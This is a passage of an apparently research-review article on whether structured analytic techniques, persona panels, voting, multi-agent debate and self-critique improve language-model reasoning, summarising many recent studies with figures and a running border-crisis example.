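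The gains in finance do not seem to come from wider coverage. The judge also scored each answer on six qualities, including breadth, defined as covering several distinct directions that the case supported. In finance, the average breadth score was 4.10 out of 5 without the techniques and 4.06 with them. Kimi K2.5's finance rating rose by 207 points while its breadth score fell from 4.19 to 4.08, though its insight score rose from 3.09 to 3.40. Most scores were near the top of the scale, so such small differences mean little, but there is no sign in them that the techniques filled more blind spots. The reference hypotheses, which came from the original documents, scored 5.00 for breadth, higher than every model with or without the techniques.

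### Alternatives that disappear from the final answer

One possible reason for the lower ratings is what Zhong and colleagues call candidate compression. In several of the working notes they inspected, particularly in the agent mode, a model identified a range of plausible explanations and then left some out of its final answer. The researchers did not count how often this happened or test whether it caused the lower ratings.

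In the border crisis, a model might list an exercise, coercion, invasion and internal policing as possible explanations while brainstorming. It might then fill in an ACH matrix, find that coercion ranks first and write an answer that discusses only coercion and an exercise. Its notes would have 100 percent coverage and its answer 50 percent. Someone who read only the answer would assume the model had never considered internal policing.

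An analyst could guard against this by reading the notes, or by telling the model to list every hypothesis it considered and give a reason for each one it dropped. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a more formal version, in which an AI agent logs each hypothesis and eventually marks it as supported, refuted or dormant. More capable models generated more hypotheses and reached verdicts on them. In one run, a weaker model proposed three hypotheses and abandoned them all, without linking any of its calculations to them. Each model had only three runs, and the comparison measured how fully the models used the log, not whether the log improved their conclusions.

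### Filling in the matrix

To rate evidence in an ACH matrix, a model has to work out what each hypothesis predicts. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, tested this step without using ACH. They simulated organisms with one hidden fault and 20 genes, which were invented so that models could not rely on known biology. Seven models read the same records of earlier experiments and had to decide which of two faults was present.

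The models were right 88 to 100 percent of the time when the prompt included the result each fault would produce in every experiment, but only 51 to 74 percent of the time when they had to work out those predictions themselves. They could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it, but they often could not tell what each explanation implied. In the border crisis, an analyst might therefore get better ratings by first writing down what an exercise, an invasion and the other explanations would each look like on the ground.

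The models also struggled to recognise evidence that does not distinguish between explanations. When both faults predicted almost the same result, only 30 to 53 percent of answers correctly treated it as uninformative. The models usually chose the fault whose prediction was numerically closer. An ACH matrix filled in this way would give weight to evidence such as full troop trains, which fit every explanation. People in Karvetski and Mandel's experiment made a similar mistake with worthless informants.

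People can correct such ratings if they can see them. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a model marks evidence as supporting or opposing rival claims and the user can overrule the model. Four professionals tried the system, but the study did not measure whether their conclusions became more accurate.

*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested models including GPT-4 on exercises written to train intelligence analysts. The models were given up to 111 short reports, some of them irrelevant, and asked for the plot behind them. The researchers built a system that grouped related reports into trees, one for each line of investigation. On one exercise, this raised the F1 score for picking out relevant reports from 0.65 to 0.81. The models' accounts of the plot remained superficial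 and missed connections that the reports only implied. Current models are far more capable, so the study would be worth repeating.

### Looking for contrary evidence

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) tested whether models look for evidence against their own guesses, as ACH is meant to make analysts do. It used a puzzle with a correct answer, taken from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to learn whether each one fitted. Many guessed a narrow rule, such as even numbers, and kept testing triples that obeyed it. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order, which they could have discovered sooner by trying a triple that broke their guessed rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

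Language models made the same mistake. The researchers turned two remedies developed for people into prompts. One told the model to pick a property of its last triple and test the opposite. The other asked it to find two rules at once, the hidden rule and a rule for all the triples that broke it. With these prompts, the success rate of six models that reasoned before answering rose from 42 percent to an average of 56 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, improved only from 73 to 78 percent.

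The prompts were less reliable for five models that answered without reasoning first. Testing opposites raised their average success rate from 19 to 25 percent, while looking for two rules lowered it to 13 percent.

This comparison is fairer than HypoArena's in one respect, because every model had 45 turns with or without the prompts. But the reasoning models usually wrote more per turn with the prompts. The hidden rules were also generally broad, which favours searching for counterexamples. With a narrow rule, a triple that fits the current guess can also prove it wrong.

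### Premortems

In a premortem, planners imagine that their plan has failed and work out why. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested a similar method on cooking plans, using a simulator to find the errors. Some errors had no immediate effect, such as slicing raw chicken and then using the same board for salad. Before each step, the prompt told the model to predict what the step would change, check for hazards and revise the step if necessary.

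| Share of 100 plans without errors | Plain prompt | Checking each step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% |

The models received no feedback from the simulator while planning, so the improvement came from knowledge they already had. For GPT-5.4, tracking changes without checking for hazards left hidden errors at about 1.1 per plan, while checking for hazards alone halved them. This is some of the clearest evidence that a prompt can help a model notice its own omissions, although the method also made the model do more work than a plain prompt.

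The benefit may not carry over to forecasting. Schoenegger and colleagues included a premortem among their 38 prompts, and it improved the Brier score by only 0.008, which was not statistically significant. In their second experiment, combining the premortem with a request to imagine different scenarios gave no improvement. The prompt closest to ACH is probably the one to propose, evaluate and select, which made forecasts worse. Imagining what could go wrong can help a cook foresee that a dirty board will contaminate a salad, but imagining how an event might happen gives a forecaster little new information about whether it will.

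Asking a model to look for failures can make its confidence more realistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chances of completing a task. Some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded 22 percent of the time. Telling agents to look for bugs gave the closest match between predicted and actual success.

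### Assumption checks

Models seldom volunteer the assumptions behind an analysis. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined models' methods for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. The prompt told the models to learn only from people who had received no intervention. This approach works only under certain assumptions, including that these people resemble those who did receive an intervention, once the analyst accounts for recorded differences. An initial set of models named at least one such assumption in 2.4 percent of the relevant answers, and a set of frontier models did so in 21.1 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception on the child-welfare task, where it named an assumption in 29 of 30 answers.

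These figures suggest that many models could benefit from an explicit assumptions check, but they do not show that the check would find the right assumptions. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) had models extract the assumptions in a question and judge whether any were false, and found that weak checking made answers to general questions worse. In the border crisis, a model that rejected a sound assumption about the neighbour's supply lines could replace a correct assessment with a mistaken one.

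## Several personas debating or voting

A user can give several personas the same question and combine their answers by vote or through multi-agent debate, in which several model instances answer, read each other's answers and revise. In the largest test with equal budgets, debating personas were more accurate than a single plain answer but less accurate than a vote among the same number of plain answers.

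### Why combining answers has a limit

Suppose n personas each estimate the probability of an invasion. Let s² be the variance of each persona's error, a measure of how widely the errors scatter from one question to the next, and let r be the correlation between any two personas' errors. Then

variance of the average's error = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Adding personas shrinks only the second term. With nine personas, the variance falls to 0.29s² if r is 0.2, but only to 0.82s² if r is 0.8. When r is 0.8, the variance stays above 0.8s² no matter how many personas are added.

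Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, express the same result as the number of independent answers that would be equally reliable:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

If the errors in nine answers have a correlation of 0.2, the answers are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and at 0.8 they are equivalent to about 1.2. The errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, so the three forecasts together would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

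The formula covers only errors that vary around zero. If all the personas also lean the same way by an average amount b, then

mean squared error = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

and b² stays the same however many personas there are. In the border crisis, personas that all believe the neighbour's army cannot supply an invasion before spring will all put the probability of invasion too low, and so will their average.

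Voting has a similar limit. If a model answers a question with two possible answers correctly 60 percent of the time, the majority of nine independent answers is right about 73 percent of the time. If the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 27 percent of the time, and adding votes makes the result worse.

### Averaging two estimates from one person

Psychologists have tested whether people can get some of the benefit of a second opinion by disagreeing with themselves. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Half then had to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a second estimate. The other half simply estimated again.

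Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by 4.1 percent for students who had argued against themselves and by 0.3 percent for the others. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's reduced the error by 7.1 percent. The researchers found similar gains when people forecast a Swiss election twice, once from their own perspective and once from that of someone unlike them, which resembles persona prompting.

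Averaging works best when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. If the true value is 100, estimates of 110 and 80 average 95, which is closer than either. If the first estimate is too high by e₁ and the second has an error of e₂, their average beats the first estimate whenever

−3e₁ < e₂ < e₁

The second estimate can therefore be almost three times as far off as the first and still help, as long as it errs in the opposite direction.

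White and Antonakis (2013) disputed the students' result. They noted that 20 percent of the plain second estimates were identical to the first, compared with 1 percent in the group that argued against itself. The special instructions had no advantage on a measure of accuracy that this difference did not affect. Herzog and Hertwig's reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), defended their measure but agreed that the advantage depends on which measure researchers use.

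A later method is even more like a perspective prompt. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates*, ran five experiments with 6,425 adults. Some made their second estimate as a friend they often disagreed with, which made the average of their two estimates more accurate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*, the two researchers write that taking the view of a friend participants usually agreed with worked no better than a plain second guess. But Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalysed the data and called the benefit illusory, because the original analysis had not allowed for the instruction working better on some questions than on others.

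*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2025) then reported new experiments, two of them with 120 questions, such as what percentage of the world's tea comes from China. The correlation between first and second estimates was about 0.75 when people guessed again as themselves and 0.33 when they answered as the friend. The extra variety helped mainly on hard questions. The friend's view gave the better average in 42 of 60 comparisons for the hardest quarter of questions, but in only 20 of 60 for the easiest quarter.

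Herzog and Hertwig's inequality explains this pattern. When a first guess is 5 points too high, the second must fall within a 20-point range for the average of the two to be more accurate than the first. When the first guess is 25 points too high, the range is 100 points. A very different second opinion is therefore likely to make a good estimate worse and a bad one better, and an analyst seldom knows in advance which kind they have.

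A panel of personas is more like a crowd than like one person guessing twice. *From inner diversity to outer crowds* reanalysed experiments in which people guessed twice to see what happens when a whole crowd is told to take a disagreeing view. Doing so spread the crowd's estimates more widely but did not make the crowd more accurate on average.

### How a debate works

Averaging and voting combine answers without any chance to revise them. The usual procedure for debate between language models comes from Yilun Du and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that it improved the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes the procedure as follows:

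1. Several agents, which may be copies of one model, answer the question independently and give their reasons.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers, with an instruction to treat them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round becomes the final answer.

An agent that has made a slip may notice it on reading a correct solution. But an agent with the right answer may also give it up because the others disagree. Choi and colleagues (2025) proposed a mathematical model in which these effects cancel out. If pₜ is the share of agents with the right answer in round t, then

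expected value of pₜ₊₁ = pₜ

On this account, the gain comes from voting, and the discussion adds nothing on average. Du and colleagues' comparison with a single agent could not rule this out, because three agents that debate for three rounds produce nine answers, and a vote among nine answers produced without debate also tends to beat a single answer.

### Twenty-three models with equal budgets

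*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with a vote among the same number of answers. The five tasks were arithmetic, school mathematics problems, academic questions, common-sense questions and short biographies of computer scientists. The study used 23 openly available models, most of them small, because the strongest models score so highly on these tasks that debate has little left to improve.

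The main comparison was between three agents debating for three rounds and self-consistency with nine independent answers, which matched the debate's budget. Some debates also used personas from a list of 50 eccentric reasoning styles, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, the researchers picked the three personas that differed most.

| Percentage correct | One answer | Debate, no personas | Vote among nine answers | Debate with personas |
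|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| **Average** | **80.4** | **84.4** | **84.8** | **81.9** |

Debate without personas was four points more accurate than a single answer, but the vote did as well or slightly better. The two methods differed significantly only on common sense, where the vote was more accurate. Debate also required the models to process 3.4 times as much text, mainly because each agent had to reread the others' answers in every round.

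Personas removed more than half of debate's gain, leaving an improvement of only 1.5 points over a single plain answer.

The averages don't show how much results differed between models. With personas, Ministral 3 8B's arithmetic score in debate fell from 96 to 54 percent, while Phi-4's rose from 66 to 93 percent, so a researcher who tested only one of these models could have concluded either that personas hurt or that they help.

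Judge models checked the claims in each biography against a reference article. Of the claims they could check, 54.6 percent were correct in single biographies, 55.6 percent in debates and 51.8 percent in debates with personas. Nine independent biographies reached 64.6 percent, partly because their claims were pooled before scoring. It is doubtful that personas reduced accuracy, because the drop was significant with Google's judge model but absent with both of OpenAI's.

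Ferreira and colleagues also found that technical limits can change the result of such comparisons. A debate's transcript grows with each round, and five models ran out of room and returned blank answers, which counted as wrong. Debate at first trailed a vote with matching temperature settings by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 once the models had enough room. On a harder science test, a cap on the length of reasoning had instead lowered the scores of answers given without debate. Lifting the cap turned a 3.2-point lead for debate into a 0.6-point deficit.

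### From near-identical to very different personas

The personas may have lowered accuracy because agents so unlike one another could not build on each other's arguments. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues assembled 11 teams of three for each model, ranging from almost identical personas to very different ones. They computed an embedding of each persona's description and put the cosine similarities between the three into a matrix S. The measure of variety was the matrix's determinant:

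variety = det(S)

For two personas with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c², so a similarity of 0.9 gives a variety of 0.19 and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.96. With three personas, the determinant is also close to 0 if any two are nearly the same and close to 1 if all three are unrelated.

Teams with nearly identical personas did worst, scoring 4.3 points lower than debate without personas in school mathematics, 4.2 lower on academic questions and 7.3 lower on common sense. More varied teams did better, by 2.9 points on academic questions for example, but on average even the most varied teams scored below debate without personas. Agents with nearly the same persona should understand one another best, so poor communication cannot be the main problem.

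Ferreira and colleagues call the loss a "persona tax". They think that playing any role uses up capacity that a small model needs for the question. More capable models tended to lose less, which supports this explanation. The length of a persona's description explained less than 9 percent of the differences in loss between personas, so the extra words in the prompt were not the main cause.

Agents given varied personas disagreed no more in the first round than agents given near-identical ones. This is a serious problem for persona panels, which need their members to make different errors. The result is also hard to reconcile with Ferreira and colleagues' suggestion that varied personas at least make different mistakes, which a vote can then cancel out.

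The near-identical teams may also have done badly because their personas judge everything by a single measure, a kind of role that may suit these questions poorly. Some personas in the study lowered scores by up to 21 points more than others did. Testing many teams, each made of three copies of a different persona, would show whether similarity itself lowers scores.

These results may not apply to a panel that an analyst would use. The study deliberately used odd personas, such as a Zen master for arithmetic, whereas an analyst studying a border crisis could choose relevant ones, such as a supply officer. Larger models may also work better with personas. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model tested, scored 87 percent on academic questions with personas and 83 percent with the vote, though this is one model and 100 questions. The study did not test personas voting without debating, and its main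 comparisons used questions with fixed answers, which cannot measure coverage.

### Teams of different models

If giving one model several personas does not vary its errors enough, combining different models might. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models each. When a team's majority answer was wrong in the first round, debate overturned it 63.7 percent of the time in mixed teams and 42.9 percent of the time in single-model teams.

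The benefit also depends on how often debate overturns a correct majority. If a team's majority is initially right on 80 of 100 questions, overturning 60 percent of the wrong majorities gains 12 correct answers, but overturning 10 percent of the right ones loses eight. In the actual mixed teams, debate averaged 88.4 percent, while a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models averaged 89.4. The gap was nearly the same on a second set of questions.

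The models' ability mattered more than their variety. Debating teams of three strong models averaged 93.7 percent, while teams of three weak ones averaged 75.6. Debate significantly beat voting only in the strong teams, where the margin was 0.44 points. Mixing models still helped, since some weaker teams beat their own best member by ten points or more on academic and common-sense questions. In those cases, voting gained 16.4 points and debate gained 13.5.

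Wynn and colleagues found that debate could do more damage. They put GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B into ten different groups of three and compared each group's vote after debate with a vote on its first answers. On common-sense questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On academic questions, it lowered accuracy in seven groups, and the group with one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40 to 28 percent. On school mathematics, it raised accuracy in six groups. Agents often gave up correct answers after reading incorrect arguments. The debates used more answers than the votes they were compared with, so having fewer answers can't explain the losses.

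Ferreira and colleagues' agents were less easily misled. They corrected a wrong answer in 7.6 percent of cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 4.0 percent. In ten of the mixed teams, the first exchange raised average accuracy from 84.6 to 87.2 percent, and further rounds added almost nothing. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain their conflicting results. In both, longer discussion did not reliably improve answers.

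Nguyen and colleagues tried to keep the majority from overwhelming other views. Before each round, another model selected the answers that disagreed most with one another and with the majority, and the agents read only those. Across four small models, average accuracy was 1.1 to 5.9 points higher than with a majority vote. The agents also saw confidence scores and the previous round's vote, but adding either without the selection helped less. The selection therefore seems to have contributed to the gain, although it required extra model calls.

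### Where debate has helped

Some of the more favourable results come from larger models. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, comparing methods that took similar amounts of computing time. A single answer was right 64.3 percent of the time, the best vote 68.7 percent and the best debate 70.0 percent. Mixture-of-agents, in which models merge one another's drafts, reached 71.4 percent. Debate's lead over voting is small enough to be chance. Debate also had more settings to choose from, since the researchers could vary both the number of agents and the number of rounds.

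Even when debate improves accuracy, it may require much more text. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate raised a small reasoning model's score on hard academic questions from 85 to 90 percent, but used 14.6 times as much text as a single answer. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, and that many of its wins and losses cancelled out.

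Forecasts give somewhat better evidence that discussion itself can help. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast 202 events, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and update their own. The researchers took the middle of each group's three forecasts and scored it by

log loss = −log(probability given to what actually happened)

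When all three models in a mixed group had the same background information, discussion lowered the average loss from 0.501 to 0.481, or about 4 percent. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve, even though they also got a second attempt, so the extra answers alone do not easily explain the mixed groups' gain. But the researchers ran four such comparisons without correcting for that, and this result (p = 0.017) would narrowly miss the usual corrected threshold of 0.0125 (0.05 divided by four).

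Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found a clearer benefit with three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models exchanged short messages until they agreed or had each sent ten messages. In one task, they estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar. The average of a group's first estimates had a squared error of 0.195 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.164 for the answer the group agreed on. Discussion also helped the models judge research papers, detect sabotage by an AI agent and forecast World Cup matches.

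In the jar task, discussion seems to have reduced an error the models shared. Averaging 36 independent estimates should have removed most of the error the estimates didn't share, yet the average of 12 group answers was more accurate. Showing the models each other's numbers without letting them talk helped less. As in the forecasting study, groups of copies gained nothing.

Discussion may have done better in these two studies because their answers were numbers or probabilities, whereas Ferreira and colleagues' main comparisons used questions with a single right answer. Neither study tested personas, and both found a benefit only when the models themselves differed, so they offer little support for a panel of personas on one model.

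### Disagreement on the surface

A debate among models can look like a thorough test of an answer even when no model changes its answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of models, some made up entirely of GPT-5.6 models, discuss 50 political and social questions, with a prompt at each turn telling the model to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies when told to be friendly and 10 to 19 percent when told to be hostile. Yet in 92 to 97 percent of comparisons, a model ended with the option it had chosen at the start.

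Keeping an opinion is not a mistake when a question has no correct answer, and Qian did not measure whether the answers improved. After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B usually kept its conclusion but went from completely to mostly agreeing with its own earlier reasoning. Still, when an analyst tells a panel to argue fiercely, the fierceness is not a sign that the conclusion has survived a hard test.

Voting and debate can also remove the answer an analyst most needs to see. Suppose four personas explain the troop movement as an exercise and the fifth suggests internal policing. A vote returns only the exercise. A debate may persuade the fifth persona to agree with the others. Wynn and colleagues cite research in which minority agents tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it was right. Anyone using a panel to improve coverage should save each persona's first answer before any vote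 or debate.

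## A model criticising its own answer

In self-critique, a user asks a model to find and fix the mistakes in its own answer, without a panel or outside information. This improves accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils. Models in 2023 often spoiled more than they corrected, and results for 2026 models depend heavily on how good the first answer was.

### Where the process can fail

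Self-critique has four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It writes a critique of the answer.
3. It revises the answer to deal with the critique.
4. The model, the user or a fixed rule decides which version to keep.

Suppose the first answer about the border crisis leaves out internal policing and gives invasion a low probability on the doubtful assumption that the neighbour's army cannot supply an invasion before spring. The critique may miss both problems because the same model wrote the answer. It may also wrongly call sound evidence for coercion weak. The revision may then drop coercion, much as models using structured techniques sometimes lost explanations between their notes and their final answers. Many procedures keep the revision automatically, even if it is worse than the first answer.

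### Repaired and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its review repairs 6 of the 30 wrong answers and spoils 5 of the 70 right ones. It now has 71 right answers, so 11 changes have raised accuracy by one point. If a is the accuracy before the review, f the share of wrong answers repaired and s the share of right answers spoiled, then

accuracy after review = a + (1 − a)f − as

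Review therefore helps only when f/s is greater than a/(1 − a). At 70 percent accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 2.3 times the spoiling rate. At 90 percent, it has to be more than nine times the spoiling rate, because there are nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one to repair.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of change on 116 programming problems. The reviewing model read each task along with the first draft and had to return a final version without running any code.

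| Writer | Reviewer | Right before | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

Self-critique clearly helped GPT-5.5 but did not help Claude. Claude had spent more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 on each first draft, and the researchers suggest that Claude had already caught most of the errors a reader could find.

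In the cases that Xiang and colleagues read, helpful reviews tended to fix one detail, while harmful ones replaced a working design. The prompt may have encouraged the replacements by always asking for a final program. Asking the reviewer to decide first whether anything needs changing might do less harm, but the researchers did not test that.

The study also had no budget-matched control, such as having GPT-5.5 write a second draft from scratch and choose between the two, which might have improved its results too. Claude solved 106 problems alone, two more than when it reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts, so it may mostly have been solving the problems again when it reviewed them.

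### Why early results looked better than they were

Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on the answer key. In those cases, the experimenters had stopped the review as soon as the model reached the right answer. A user who doesn't know the answer can't do this. The table compares that procedure with two rounds of unaided self-critique.

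| Percentage correct | First answer | Self-critique | Review stopped by answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

With the answer key, the model never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, so its accuracy cannot fall. GPT-3.5 abandoned many correct answers to the common-sense questions when it didn't have the key. The wrong options often looked relevant, and Huang and colleagues think that asking the model to find problems pushed it towards one of them.

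One round of self-critique takes three model calls, for the answer, the critique and the revision. It lowered GPT-3.5's mathematics score from 75.9 to 75.1 percent. In a separate experiment with an earlier version of the model, a vote among three answers written without critique raised the score from 76.7 to 82.5 percent.

Some of the reported gains came from hints in the critique prompt. In one task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly tell it to use them all. The critique prompt included a question about missing concepts, and self-critique raised the share used from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When Huang and colleagues changed the first prompt to tell the model to use every concept, it used 81.8 percent, and self-critique then lowered this to 75.1 percent. The interior minister persona gives the model a similar hint about internal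 policing.

A newer study, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), found more favourable results. Self-correction improved on the baseline prompt, most consistently in tasks where answers are easy to verify, though some stronger models gained little. However, the study had no budget-matched control.

### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct its own mistake even when it knows enough to do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The simplest errors were of the kind "1 + 1 is 3", and the hardest came from real model solutions to mathematics problems. Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

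self-correction blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On the simplest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7 percent of the time when the error was the user's and 42.7 percent of the time when the error was its own, a blind spot of 57 percent. The average blind spot for 14 openly available models that do not reason before answering was 64.5 percent.

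Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this average by 89.3 percent. On errors in school mathematics, it raised accuracy from 18.3 to 79.6 percent, close to the 88.1 percent reached when the errors were in a user's message. "But" and "However" raised it to about 60 percent.

Tsui attributes the problem to training. Common collections of example conversations contain almost no phrases that signal a correction, because people prefer polished answers. Text written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is full of them. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of such reasoning cut its blind spot by 76 percent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the newest models may not need the word "Wait".

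Every answer in the test contained an error, so the results show that "Wait" leads to more corrections, but not how often it would make a model abandon a correct answer.

The planted errors may also have been easier to correct than errors the models made themselves. When Tsui showed small models their own mistakes as if a user had made them, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Pasting these models' answers into a new conversation as if someone else had written them would therefore have exposed few of the errors.

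### Which critic to use

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews in a fresh conversation with a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and then planted five errors in each. Its reviews had an F1 score of 0.27 in the original conversation and 0.29 in a new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking for a second review in the original conversation did not help, as that review scored only 0.22.

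Giving the model a sceptic's role is the option closest to a perspective prompt and the least tested. In the nearest comparison, Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the critique prompt on GPT-4 Turbo. In one, they told the model to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect" and to report serious problems. In another, they asked it to verify the answer and explain. After one round, the mathematics score fell from 91.5 percent to 88.0 with the first wording and 91.0 with the second. No wording raised accuracy on either of the two tests, but none assigned a persona, so asking the model to act as a sceptical auditor might work better or worse.

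A different model may catch errors that the writer overlooks. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 0.32 when it saw only the text, as Claude did in the new conversation, but the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. One review by each model found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come largely from adding a better reviewer, regardless of its independence.

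Song's comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. A program matched findings to the planted errors partly by comparing Korean words, and most of Claude's reviews in that round were in English. In the other available rounds, the lowest share of errors found was 45 percent for mixed pairs and 30 percent for pairs of Claude reviews.

Both reviewers were poor at noticing omissions. Claude, reviewing in a new conversation, found 48 percent of factual errors but only 19 percent of missing functions. GPT-5.4, which also saw the original request, found 58 percent and 21 percent, respectively. A missing function, like a missing explanation for a troop movement, leaves no text for a reviewer to object to. None of these studies tested whether self-critique adds relevant explanations to an analysis, and Song's figures give little reason to expect that it often would.

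An outside check can add information that rereading cannot. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which models corrected themselves better after running their code or using search engines and calculators. Outside checks can also catch a reviewer's mistakes. In Song's experiment, about 7 percent of the false alarms from other companies' reviewer models were apparently claims that a real tool or feature did not exist, which a quick search could have settled.

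In the border crisis, an analyst could look up how much the neighbour's railway can carry. If the brigades would need 2,000 tonnes of supplies a day and the line can deliver 3,000, the claim that the army cannot supply an invasion before spring needs some other support.

No experiment described here compares all four options (the same model, the same model acting as a sceptic, a different model and an outside check) on the same answers. Huang and colleagues' answer key, which works like a perfect outside check, improved accuracy in every row of the table above, but real checks are less reliable.

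### Several voices within one model's reasoning

The best evidence that a shift of perspective inside one model can improve its answers comes from reasoning models, whose written reasoning often resembles an argument. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with related models without the same reasoning training on 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, science and mathematics. The researchers used another language model to identify changes of viewpoint and disagreements in the written reasoning. After they adjusted for length, changes of viewpoint were 21 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart.

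The judge model identified five voices in the reasoning on one chemistry problem, including a sceptic that rechecked assumptions, although no prompt had assigned these roles. The judge could also estimate fairly well how many people had spoken in transcripts of real debates. Those debates had several actual speakers, whereas the judge may have counted ordinary checking in a model's reasoning as a separate voice.

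These comparisons cannot show that the voices improve accuracy, because reasoning models differ from others in many ways. Kim and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They found a pattern of internal activity that usually accompanies conversational expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles. A typical puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

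Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Randomly chosen conversational patterns also raised accuracy, by about four points more than randomly chosen patterns unrelated to conversation. Disturbing the model therefore does not fully explain the gain.

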